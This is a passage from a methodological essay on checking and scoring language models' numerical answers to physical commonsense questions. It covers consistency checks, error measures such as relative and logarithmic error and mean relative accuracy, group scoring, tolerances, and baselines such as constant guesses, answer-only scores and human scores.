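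| Scaling exponent | $\ln(\hat t_2/\hat t_1) \,/\, \ln(h_2/h_1) \approx 0.5$ | 0.8 seconds from 2 metres, 1.6 from 4 metres |
| Limiting case | $\hat T \to T_{\text{room}}$ as time passes | Tea left out overnight in a 20 °C room is still at 35 °C |
| Conserved total | $\hat m_1 + \hat m_2 \approx M$ | 300 g of water, poured into two glasses, becomes 180 g and 140 g |

The first check is to ask the same question several times, because the variation in the answers affects how to read the other checks. *QUANTIPHY*, a benchmark that asks for sizes and speeds in short videos, reports answers that varied between runs even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should pick its most likely token every time. If a model's answers to the same question vary between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds, a change of that size after rewording can't be attributed to the new wording. A tester can ask each version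 several times and compare the medians. Requiring exact equality would be too strict, since Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, got 33.79 from a model on one run and 33.7925 on another.

A rewording must describe the same case. "Knocked off a kitchen table" doesn't mean the same as "dropped from one metre", because most tables are lower than that. For questions that compare two items, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses both orders of mention and four wordings for every pair.

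A tester can change the units in the question, as in the table, or in the answer. If the question asks for milliseconds instead of seconds, the number should be exactly 1,000 times as large. Atta-Duncan wrote 3,600 short problems and restated their quantities in smaller units, as fractions, as percentages, in number words or in scientific notation. With $z_g$ for the answer to version $g$ and $y$ for the true answer, a problem counts as invariant if

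$$z_g = z_h \quad \text{for all versions } g, h$$

and as correct if $z_g = y$ for all of them.

Faults in the grading program can look like faults in the model. At first, Atta-Duncan's program could not read a number written as 8.23 × 10³, which caused most of the failures it recorded. Models can also make mistakes when a question mixes units. In "110 cm or 1.2 m?", 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models seem to weigh these two cues separately instead of converting both lengths to one unit, and that they do worse when the lengths are close.

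When checking transitivity, the tester has to decide how to treat ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models that judge texts, counts a triple as a failure if $A$ ties with $B$ and $B$ ties with $C$, but $A$ doesn't tie with $C$. Most of the failures it found were of this type. For physical quantities, such answers can be sensible. If a tie means "within 50 grams", mugs of 300, 340 and 380 grams produce this pattern. With the same 50-gram threshold, however, judging $A$ heavier than $B$, $B$ heavier than $C$, and $A$ about the same as $C$ would be a contradiction, because $A$ would be more than 100 grams heavier than $C$.

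The check is also easy to pass if the objects are far apart on the scale. *VIPHY* (Singh, Qasemi and Chen, 2022) made new pairs by chaining known size comparisons, so "$A$ is larger than $B$" and "$B$ is larger than $C$" gave the pair $A$ and $C$. The text-only models did better on average on the chained pairs than on the original ones, partly because chaining tends to pair objects from opposite ends of the scale. Triples of objects that are close together on the scale are a harder test.

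In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two quantities, such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately to estimate each one. They define internal consistency as the share of comparisons that agree with the order of the model's own estimates. They also score how often the comparisons are right and how often the estimates put the pair in the right order, and found that the estimates gave the right order more often than the comparisons did. The score for estimates, which they call numerical accuracy, depends only on the order, so a model whose river lengths were all ten times too great would still get full marks.

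The three scores constrain one another. If a model gets a share $p$ of the comparisons right and its estimates order a share $q$ of the pairs correctly, its internal consistency $c$ satisfies

$$|p + q - 1| \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|$$

because on each pair, with ties left out, the comparison and the estimates agree only if both are right or both are wrong. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, consistency must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. High consistency doesn't require high accuracy, since a model with $p = q = 0.5$ could score 1.

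A monotonicity check works only when the quantity moves in one direction. Water contracts as it cools to 4 °C and expands as it cools further, so a model should give a kilogram of water a larger volume at both 0 °C and 20 °C than at 4 °C. Sporting records are a safer case, since a world record for the 100 metres can't get slower. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse record for one year than for the year before.

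The scaling exponent is a much stricter check than monotonicity, because it tests how much the answer changes. It normally requires a known law, but Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, found a version for video that needs no law. A video from one camera looks the same whether it shows a small scene close up or a large one far away, so a question about speed or size has to supply a real length, such as the diameter of a ball. If the tester multiplies every supplied length by 20, the video still fits the question, and the model's answer should also be 20 times larger. The slope should be 1 when the logarithm of the answer is plotted against the logarithm of the scale. A model that didn't use the supplied length would have a slope of 0, and one with a slope of 0.7 would multiply its answer by only about 5 when the lengths grew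 tenfold. Tan, Feng and colleagues tested eight models, whose median slopes ranged from 0.69 to 0.94.

Tan and colleagues also asked about the same law in two ways. When a sliding block becomes heavier, its stopping distance stays the same, as long as friction is proportional to weight. They asked by what factor the distance would change, and then for the new distance in metres. The two models they tested usually gave the right factor, but their distances in metres often changed when they should not have. Comparing a model's answer with its own earlier one cancels out consistent errors in reading the video but not errors that vary between runs, so repeated runs of the unchanged question are needed to show how much of the difference is noise.

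Limiting cases test a formula at both ends of its range. At zero height, the fall time should be zero. For a ball dropped from a kilometre up, the formula without air resistance gives 14 seconds, but a tennis ball would take about 45 because air resistance keeps its speed below about 22 metres per second. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses this idea in "trap tasks", which change one condition of a familiar problem so that the usual method no longer applies. Several models gave exactly the numbers the usual method would have produced.

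A test that checks totals has to use a quantity that is conserved, such as mass. Dissolving 10 grams of sugar in 200 grams of water makes 210 grams of solution. Volume can change in mixing, since 50 millilitres of pure alcohol and 50 of water make about 97. The test also needs cases where the total does change, such as a glass that someone has drunk from. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) includes both kinds of case and found that models leaned towards answering that the quantity had changed.

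### Consistent but wrong

A second invented model uses the right formula but sets gravity at half its real strength. Its times for falls of 1, 2 and 4 metres are 0.64, 0.90 and 1.28 seconds. It gives the same answers on every run, in any wording and in any unit. Its comparisons match its estimates, the times grow with height, the exponent is 0.5 throughout, and a fall from no height takes no time. It therefore passes every check that applies to a falling ball, although its times are all 41% too long.

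A model that passes the checks may therefore still be inaccurate, but a failed check proves an error and gives its minimum size. If a model gives two answers to the same question, and one is $r$ times the other, at least one of them is off by a factor of $\sqrt r$ or more, whatever the true value is. Answers of 0.5 and 0.9 seconds differ by a factor of 1.8, so at least one is off by a factor of 1.34 or more. The same reasoning applies to answers for different heights. The fall from 4 metres should take twice as long as the fall from 1 metre, but the first invented model makes it 3.2 times as long. That ratio is too large by a factor of 1.6, so at least one of the two times is off by a factor of 1.26 or more.

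Atta-Duncan separately reports answers that agreed across versions of a problem but were wrong, which occurred on at most 0.3% of problems. Those problems stated every quantity, so most errors were slips that affected only some versions. A wrong belief about how much a brick weighs would affect every version, so consistent errors are probably more common in everyday estimates than in arithmetic problems.

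### Measuring how far off a number is

Measuring accuracy does require the true value $y$. The simplest measure is the relative error,

$$e = \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y}$$

which is 0.25 for an answer that is 25% too high or too low. It treats overestimates and underestimates differently, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out for percentage errors in general. If the truth is 1 and the answer is 2, the error is 100%, but if the truth is 2 and the answer is 1, it is 50%. No positive answer, however low, can be more than 100% off, while a high one can be off by any amount.

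A model can therefore lower its average error by guessing low. Suppose a dog of unknown breed is equally likely to weigh 10 or 40 kilograms. The average relative error is 37.5% for a guess of 10, 75% for a guess of 20, and 150% for a guess of 40.

The error in logarithms,

$$\ell = \left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat y}{y}\right|$$

removes the imbalance. Half the true value and double the true value both give 0.30, and an error of a factor of ten gives 1. For the dog, all three guesses have the same average error of 0.30. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), a study of how well people read charts that cover very large ranges of values, uses this measure because of its symmetry.

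*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) turns the same quantity into a score for Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of something nobody has counted:

$$\text{score} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat y}{y}\right|\right\}$$

A model loses a third of a point for each factor of ten by which its answer is off. This suits an estimate of how much coffee people drink at a conference, but it is far too lenient for the time a ball takes to fall. The first invented model's answer of 1.6 seconds, which is 77% too long, would score 0.92.

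Mean relative accuracy is a compromise between a single pass mark and a continuous error. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced it for questions about distances and sizes in videos of rooms. They grade each answer ten times, with tolerances of 50%, 45%, 40% and so on down to 5%, and average the passes:

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \ldots,\, 0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{|\hat y - y|}{y} < 1 - \theta\right)$$

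The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that is 11% off passes the eight tolerances from 50% to 15% and scores 0.8.

| Height | True time (s) | First model (s) | Relative error | Error in logarithms | MRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.45 | 0.5 | 11% | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 2 m | 0.64 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 0.90 | 1.6 | 77% | 0.25 | 0.0 |
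| Average | | | 38% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Average for the model with half gravity | | | 41% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

All three measures rank the first model above the one that halves gravity, although the first follows no law and the other needs only one number corrected. Mean relative accuracy separates them most, because it gives generous credit for near misses and none for answers that are off by 50% or more. An answer 51% too high and one a thousand times too high both score 0. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the average, as they can with mean relative error, but it also hides them. For everyday estimates, it makes sense to report mean relative accuracy together with the median logarithmic error, and the scaling exponent wherever a law is known. The scores also need a baseline, because a model can earn some credit on any of these accuracy measures by guessing a constant value.

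### Counting a problem only if every variant is right

Group scoring gives credit for a problem only if the model solves all its variants. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ABench-Physics*, built a benchmark with 400 fixed problems at graduate or Olympiad level and 100 easier ones whose numbers a program can change. They released three variants of each of the 100. With $c_{jv}$ equal to 1 if the model solves variant $v$ of problem $j$ and 0 otherwise, the group score over $N$ problems is

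$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{j1}\,c_{j2}\,c_{j3}$$

A model gets no credit for memorising the answer to a published problem once the numbers change, or for guessing the right answer to just one variant.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning had the best score on the fixed problems, 43%. On the other 100, it scored 75% under ordinary scoring and 53% under group scoring. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models and found an average drop of 22.5 points, which they interpret as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns.

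The drop doesn't establish that, because group scores fall whenever a model is unreliable. If a model solved each variant with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others, it would solve all three only $0.75^3 = 42\%$ of the time, even without any memorisation. All 15 models have group scores above the cube of their ordinary scores. Comparing the average score on the variants with the score on the original problems would be a better test of memorisation, since an unreliable model would do equally badly on both. The number of variants also matters, as with Tang's repeated runs. A model that is right 90% of the time on each variant, independently of the others, would have a group score of 73% with three variants and 35% with ten.

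These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-graded recent models on three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources and traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the benchmark or its grader.

### How much error to accept

*ABench-Physics* accepts an answer if

$$|\hat y - y| \le 0.01\,|y|$$

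that is, if it is within 1% of the reference. This works because each problem supplies every input and specifies the unit and the number of significant figures. It would not work for the mug that falls from a kitchen table. The fall takes 0.39 seconds if the table is 75 cm high, and someone who pictures a table of 72 cm, which is just as normal, gets a time 2% shorter and fails.

The tolerance should depend on the scaling exponent as well as on the input. If an answer grows as an input to the power $b$, a small relative error in the input becomes roughly $b$ times as large in the answer. The time an object takes to fall grows with the square root of the height, so a height 10% too great makes the time only about 5% too long. The weight of a solid ball grows with the cube of its diameter, so a diameter 10% too great makes the weight 33% too great. Using one tolerance for both questions would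 be too lenient on the fall or too strict on the weight.

Disagreement among people can also set the tolerance. *SQuID* (2026), a benchmark on satellite images, had several annotators answer each question and measured their spread with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the middle one. For counts, the resulting tolerance was 19% or one object, whichever was larger. The method is better suited to quantities people can see than to hidden ones such as weight. If people all misjudge the weight of a mattress in the same way, their answers will produce a narrow band around a wrong value.

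A wider tolerance accepts more answers based on faulty physics. If a model forgets the 2 in the formula for a falling ball, its times are 29% too short, and a tolerance of 30% accepts them all. Checking the scaling exponent doesn't catch this mistake, because the missing 2 shrinks all the times in the same proportion. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, measured how often answers containing each of 97 mistakes failed, with tolerances of 0.5% to 2%. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the answers failed 71% to 100% of the time. When it typically changed the answer by less than the tolerance, they failed at most 48% of the time.

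### Telling a slip from a misunderstanding

The first invented model's 1.6 seconds for the 4-metre fall could have several causes. The model may have used the right formula but either miscalculated the square root or set gravity at a third of its real strength. Or it may have divided the height by a steady speed of 2.5 metres per second, which gives both of its answers, 1.6 seconds for 4 metres and 0.8 seconds for 2 metres.

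A calculator corrects only the square root error. The benchmark of Fermi problems lets a model write a short program for a computer to run, so the model does no arithmetic. Asking for the formula before the number would expose the mistake of assuming a steady speed, and asking for a list of assumed values would expose the mistake of using too low a value for gravity. For everyday questions, the list is often the most informative part. If a model assumes that a kitchen table is 1.5 metres high and correctly calculates that a mug takes 0.55 seconds to fall from it, the physics is right and only the height of the table is wrong.

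The size of an error can also help identify its cause. In Atta-Duncan's test, Mistral Small 4 gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten, which suggests a misplaced decimal point or a botched conversion. A time that is 0.71 times the true one suggests a missing 2 under the square root.

Graders can record these causes separately. The instructions in *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) require separate verdicts on whether the model misread the problem, whether it used the right concepts, and whether its calculations were correct. The grader must ignore arithmetic when judging the concepts. *Physics* (2025) sorts one model's wrong answers to university problems in a similar way and attributes 23.1% to wrong or missing physics and 16.2% to calculation errors after a correct set-up.

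A model can also reach an accurate number by a bad method. One *QUANTIPHY* test gave the length of a car in a video as 5,670 metres, a thousand times the real figure, to see whether GPT-5.1 would still measure the car against it. The car's width on that scale was 2,430 metres. GPT-5.1 answered 2,268, which scored 0.9 for relative accuracy. But its visible reasoning mentioned a typical width-to-length ratio for cars, and 2,268 is exactly 0.4 times 5,670. A car of unusual proportions, such as a stretch limousine, would test whether the model measures anything in the video.

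## Choosing what to compare a score with

Whether 0.9 is an impressive score for GPT-5.1's estimate of the car's width depends on how well guessing from typical proportions would score on the rest of the test. A model's score can be compared with a baseline, which is the score that a simple method or a group of people gets on the same items. Each baseline rules out a different explanation of the model's success.

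### Chance and the most common answer

Blind guessing scores 50% on average with two options and 25% with four. A model may clearly beat this without any knowledge of objects if it tends to give the answer that is most often correct. The majority-class baseline is the score for always giving that answer. In PIQA it is 50.5% on the development items, close to chance, because the right solution comes first about as often as it comes second.

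Other tests are less balanced. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) counts the answers to questions about which object is closer in CV-Bench, an image benchmark. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of its 42. A model that had learned these two patterns would score far above 50% on such questions without seeing the images.

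A common answer can also create a trend that isn't there. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, tested 16 vision-language models on computer-drawn scenes, with five questions of different kinds about each scene. The fourth question needs several steps of reasoning, and the fifth is about what would happen if the scene changed. All 16 models scored higher on the fifth, which looks like a talent for predicting the effects of a change. But for the ten models that the researchers reached through online services, always giving the most common answer would have scored 27.5% on the fourth question and 41.4% on the fifth. Jawaid and colleagues therefore adjust each score by

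$$a_{\text{adj}} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the baseline. The result is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. With $b = 0.5$ it equals $2a - 1$, the correction for guessing on two-option items.

After the adjustment, only three of the ten models improved from the fourth question to the fifth. The other seven got worse, and four of them fell below the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5's raw accuracy, for example, rose from 37.7% to 47.4%, but its adjusted score, calculated with the average baselines above, fell from 14% to 10%.

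### What the options give away

The answer-only baseline is the score a model gets when the tester deletes the question and leaves the options. For PIQA, the tester deletes the goal and checks which of the two solutions the model gives a higher probability. If the solutions alone held no clues to the correct answer, the score would be about 50%.

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Gopher, a DeepMind model that was one of the largest of its day, and on five smaller models trained on the same text. The results are dated but still the clearest demonstration of why the baseline matters. Always choosing the longest answer did no better than chance, but Gopher scored 73.2% without seeing the goals. With them it scored 80.5%, so the goals, which pose the problem, added only about 7 points.

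Chizhov and colleagues later repeated the test on the same 1,838 PIQA items with Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller and newer model. In the table, size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last two columns use the formula above, the first with chance as the baseline and the second with the answer-only score.

| Model | Size | With the goal (%) | Options alone (%) | Difference (points) | Adjusted for chance (%) | Adjusted for options alone (%) |
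|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest of the Gopher family | 44 million | 62.6 | 60.2 | 2.4 | 25 | 6 |
| Second largest | 7 billion | 77.4 | 70.0 | 7.4 | 55 | 25 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 80.5 | 73.2 | 7.3 | 61 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 86.4 | 77.1 | 9.3 | 73 | 41 |

Going from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters raised the PIQA score by 3.1 points and the answer-only score by 3.2 points. The larger model had become better at judging solutions without knowing what they were for, so the rise in its PIQA score alone doesn't show progress in physical commonsense. Hoffmann and colleagues drew the same conclusion and also estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on PIQA. Their estimate assumed that models would improve only by growing, but Gemma 3 12B beat Gopher with less than a twentieth of its parameters.

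The baseline can also reverse a comparison between two tests. Gopher scored 80.5% on PIQA and 71.1% on WinoGrande, whose questions are about which of two things a sentence refers to. Adjusted for its answer-only scores, Gopher does better on WinoGrande, with 41% against 27% on PIQA. Its WinoGrande score without the context was 50.8%, so the context was worth 20 points. Gemma also fell to chance on WinoGrande (49.8%) when Chizhov and colleagues removed the context. WinoGrande's options are single words, which leaves little for a model to exploit.

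An answer-only score can reflect physical knowledge as well as artifacts. Someone who reads only the two solutions from the outdoor pillow item can use what they know about cans and bags to guess that the trash bag is right. Putting a solid seal on a vacuum cleaner is pointless whatever the goal is. The baseline can't separate this knowledge from clues in the wording. It measures how well a model does without relating a solution to its goal, and relating the two is much of what PIQA is meant to test.

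The score also depends on how the tester removes the question. When Chizhov and colleagues replaced the goals with mock Latin filler, Gemma scored 71.4% on PIQA, almost 6 points lower than when they deleted the goals. The scoring rule has an even larger effect. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored anywhere from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, depending on how they worded the prompt and computed the score. Comparing a score obtained one way with an answer-only score obtained another way could therefore produce almost any gap. They recommend reporting the gap between the two scores or subtracting each option's own log-probability.

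The table's first row is also a small-model baseline. A model with 44 million parameters can't have learned much about household objects, yet it scored 62.6% and kept nearly all of its lead over chance when the goals were removed. If a tiny model does well on a benchmark, much of the benchmark probably doesn't require the ability it is named after. A general-purpose model is the right baseline for a claim that specialized training improved a score. If a company trains a model on videos of people handling things and reports 90% on PIQA, the videos may have had nothing to do with the score unless a general-purpose model of similar size scores clearly lower.

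### How well people do

PIQA's best-known number is the human score of 94.9%. Bisk and colleagues calculated it by majority vote, and the voters were annotators who had scored at least 90% on the qualification test. It is the score of a small committee of good test-takers, and an average person would probably get less. If three people vote and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

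$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of each voter. A committee score of 94.9% then requires voters who are right about 86% or 87% of the time. With five voters, 81% would be enough. Real voters tend to stumble on the same items, which makes voting less helpful, so the individual accuracy behind PIQA's figure was probably higher than these estimates. It still can't be read as the score of one typical person, and a model that answers once is at a disadvantage against a committee.

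People answered PIQA's development items, on which RoBERTa scored 79.2%, so RoBERTa trailed them by about 16 points, not the 18 that its test score suggests. Bisk and colleagues had also dropped items on which annotators disagreed, which removes many of the items that people get wrong. They expected that models trained on large amounts of web text might eventually do better than people on PIQA.

For the human control group on the car wash question, Wunderlich recruited 10,000 people through Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments online. They answered by tapping one of two buttons and were given no context. Chance variation in a group that large is under 1 percentage point, but the write-up doesn't describe the participants, and some may have tapped a button without reading the question. If a fifth did so, and half of those chose "drive", then about 77% of those who read the question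 chose "drive", compared with the reported 71.5% for the whole group.

Wunderlich observes that GPT-5, which was right on seven of ten attempts, answered about as reliably as the average human. But the two percentages measure different things. The human score of 71.5% is mainly the share of people who see that the car has to come along, since most of them would see it every time, while GPT-5's 70% is how often a single system gives the right answer. Wunderlich also puts 48 of the 53 models below the human score, but the correct count is 46, because seven models were right at least eight times out of ten.

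People do no better than models on some tests that look as easy as PIQA. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. A model that scored 80% on both tests would be 9 points ahead of people on this one and far behind them on PIQA, though its ability to reason about objects would be the same.

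Carelessness doesn't explain the low human score. The researchers recruited 162 people and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. When people in a second group saw the questions they had got wrong again, they often repeated the mistake and wrote a justification for it.

In one item, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The gold label is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder". Studdiford and Lupyan see this as evidence that people, like language models, match a situation to familiar patterns instead of consulting an abstract model of the world. A simpler possibility is that people followed Grice's maxim and assumed the writer had a reason to mention the stove. The natural reason to turn on a stove near a stew is to heat the stew.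 If so, nearly everyone understood the story in a way the writers hadn't intended, and the result is more reason to doubt the label than the people. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way 71% is a poor estimate of how much adults know about hot food.

Experts can set a low bar as well. *SciPredict* has 405 questions about the outcomes of recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The best models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%, so a model that matches the experts is still wrong about four times out of five. In *QUANTIPHY*, people averaged 55.6 out of 100 on mean relative accuracy and the best model 53.1, but people had to judge speeds and sizes by eye. A person who could pause the video and measure it with a ruler would do much better, so nearly matching people here is no great achievement for software that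 receives every pixel.

A human score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of who took the test and under what conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for reporting the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, what resources they could use, and any differences from the model's test. These details matter just as much for tests of physical commonsense. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026), for example, the participants included the researchers, though not those who had contributed the videos or questions, and they could replay each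 video as often as they liked. Their score is a good estimate of what careful insiders can do, but it is probably too high for anyone else.

### Baselines for numbers

With numerical answers there is no obvious chance level, so the usual starting point is a constant guess. Take the three falls from 1, 2 and 4 metres, which last 0.45, 0.64 and 0.90 seconds. Someone who answers 0.64 seconds every time is 41% too high on the first, right on the second and 29% too low on the third, for a mean relative error of about 24%. The first invented model, which answered 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds, had a mean relative error of about 38%. The skill score puts the two together:

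$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. Here it is $1 - 0.38/0.24$, or about −0.6, although the model put every pair of falls in the right order. The model that halves gravity scores even lower, about −0.8.

A negative skill score doesn't mean that the model knows less than the constant guess. The guess contains no information about height and can't rank the falls at all, whereas the model has the right direction and the wrong size. The guess also has an unfair advantage, because 0.64 is the best possible constant for these three answers and nobody could have chosen it without seeing them. Other baselines give the same model very different scores:

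| Baseline | Mean relative error (%) | Skill of the first invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.64 seconds | 24 | −0.6 |
| Always 0.5 seconds | 26 | −0.5 |
| Always 1 second | 63 | 0.4 |
| Textbook formula with gravity rounded to 10 | 1 | about −39 |

The model looks skilful compared with a baseline that always guesses one second for a fall, but very poor compared with a pupil who has a formula sheet. The tester should therefore say how they chose the baseline's constant guess, and preferably take it from other data, such as the median answer on a set of practice items.

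Skill also depends on the spread of the test values. For falls from 10 centimetres, 1 metre, 10 metres and 100 metres, the best constant guess is 0.14 seconds, with a mean relative error of 64%. A model with the same 38% error as before would then have a skill of 0.4. When a benchmark's answers are close together, a constant guess has a smaller error, so a model with a given error has a lower skill.

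Constant guesses earn credit on mean relative accuracy too. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* uses the highest score that any single constant $c$ could get,

$$b = \max_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{MRA}(c, y_n)$$

where $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ are the true answers. It does this separately for each type of question, since a count is usually below 10 while a success rate can be anything up to 100. On the three falls, answering 0.64 each time scores 0.57 and the first invented model 0.43. The effect is large in practice. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* reports that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, the room videos for which Yang and colleagues devised the measure. Always answering 2 gets full marks on those questions, and 0.4 wherever the true count is 3.

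The skill score has no unit, so it allows comparisons that raw errors don't. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a paper on predicting how the training of language models will go, reports a skill score beside its raw errors, whose units differ between data sources. One specially trained predictor scored 0.675 on two kinds of training run and −0.311 on a third. An average over all three would have hidden that it did worse than the baseline on the third.

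When a known law applies, the textbook formula with default values is a harder baseline to beat than a constant. If a question states every input, as it does for the three falls, the formula gives the answer and no model can beat it, so the comparison is interesting only when the question leaves something out. In *LLMs predict my coffee*, the blogger dynomight asked several models for an equation for the temperature of 8 ounces of boiling water in a ceramic mug weighing 1.25 pounds, in a room at 20 °C. The question didn't give the mug's shape, the humidity or the material of the table. In the experiment, the water cooled faster at first than the models had predicted, and more slowly later. dynomight judged all the predictions OK but none great.

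That result is hard to interpret without a baseline. Newton's law of cooling, with the same default heat loss as for the open mug of tea, puts the water at about 88 °C after five minutes, but this ignores the cold mug. If the mug absorbs 850 joules per kilogram for each degree, a typical value for ceramic, the water and mug would settle at about 73 °C before any heat escaped to the room. A formula with a quick drop towards 73 °C followed by slow cooling has the same general shape as the measurements. If a model's equation can't beat that formula, it has added little to what dynomight could have found in an old physics textbook.

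The prior-only baseline is the score a model gets by guessing a typical value without using the details of the case. *QUANTIPHY* approximates it by removing the video and keeping the text, which names the objects and gives one real measurement, such as a ball's diameter. On a subset of 161 questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 56.1 with the video to 39.0 without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60.9 to 46.1. Grok 4.1 fell only from 47.5 to 44.3, so most of its score came from informed guessing.

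GPT-5's score instead rose from 34.2 with the video to 50.8 without it. This may be partly because the benchmark averages only over questions to which a model gave a usable number, so the two scores might cover different questions. Even so, 50.8 shows how well a model can score on this test by guessing. Of the 21 models, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50.8 with the video. If each model is compared only with its own score without the video, a model that guesses badly can seem good at using the video, so the table should also include the best score achieved without it.

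### Which baselines to report

Some baselines belong in every report, and others depend on what the report claims:

| Baseline | What beating it rules out | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or best constant guess | The model has only learned which answers are frequent | Always |
| Score with the key information removed (the goal, the video or the measurements) | The model can answer without the part of the item that poses the problem | Always |
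| Textbook formula with default values | A formula sheet would do as well | When a known law covers the case |
| Small model | The items need little more than familiar phrasing | When the test is new |
| General-purpose model of similar size | The special training made no difference | When the report credits special training |
| People | Any adult would do as well | When the report compares models with people |

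The two baselines that belong in every report are also the easiest to get, since a tester can compute the first from the gold labels and get the second by running the same model again. Chance doesn't need its own row because it follows from the number of options.

A baseline needs a grader that works. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) tested models on six video benchmarks without the video, and accuracy stayed above chance on all of them. It fell to about chance only when the question was removed too. On one of the six, QBench-Video, where chance is about 37%, the benchmark's own scoring program gave the run without video 17.3%, while a better program for reading the answers gave the same run 50.8%. Subtracting the first figure instead of the second from a model's score with video would overstate the videos' contribution by 33.5 points.

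## How models do on direction and on size

A guess is more likely to get a direction right than a size. An experiment comparing the two should therefore test both on the same cases and score each against its own baseline. Existing experiments on physical questions do only part of this, and their results do not all agree.

### Worlds with different laws

In ordinary physics, a model may give the right size because it has seen the answer before. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* avoids this by describing worlds with different physical laws. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. The models were not shown the laws. Each model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, worked out rules that explained them, restated the rules precisely, predicted what would happen in new cases, and looked for mistakes in its own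 work. Each step ran in a fresh session that contained only the text of earlier answers. Each model went through each world five times, for 15 trials per world. Two language models graded the answers, and a person settled the cases on which they disagreed.

In the simplest world, speed is proportional to the push. A block moves at a steady speed while a hand pushes it and stops the moment the hand lets go. Falling objects also keep a steady speed, so a fall from a tower twice as high takes twice as long, rather than 1.41 times as long as in the real world. The models made 45 predictions that called for a ratio. None had the wrong direction, and none used the real world's ratio instead of the invented one. The observations helped a great deal, though, because the models only had to double or halve. One observation states that twice the effort gives exactly twice the pace, and another that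 a block twice as heavy moves at half the pace.

A second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. The predictions for this world were mostly qualitative, so they give little evidence of how well models predict sizes.

In the third, Decay World, everything that an observer can measure shrinks by 1% a second, whether it is the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of sealed tea, the spin of a flywheel or the radius of an orbit. A quantity that starts at $q_0$ is therefore

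$$q(t) = q_0 \times 0.99^{t}$$

after $t$ seconds. A flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second should be down to 73 after 100 seconds. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right. The other 23 had the right direction and the wrong size.

Most often, the model had applied the decay to energy and then worked back to the quantity the question asked for. A flywheel's energy grows with the square of its spin, so if energy fell by 1% a second, the spin would fall by only about half a percent, and the flywheel would still be turning at 121 radians per second after 100 seconds. This contradicts the observations, one of which describes a top that slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, which is 1% a second for the spin itself.

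The models got every direction right, but so would a model that always answered "less", because everything in Decay World declines. Their answers do show that they accepted the premise, since in ordinary physics a flywheel without friction would keep its speed and the right answer would be "no change".

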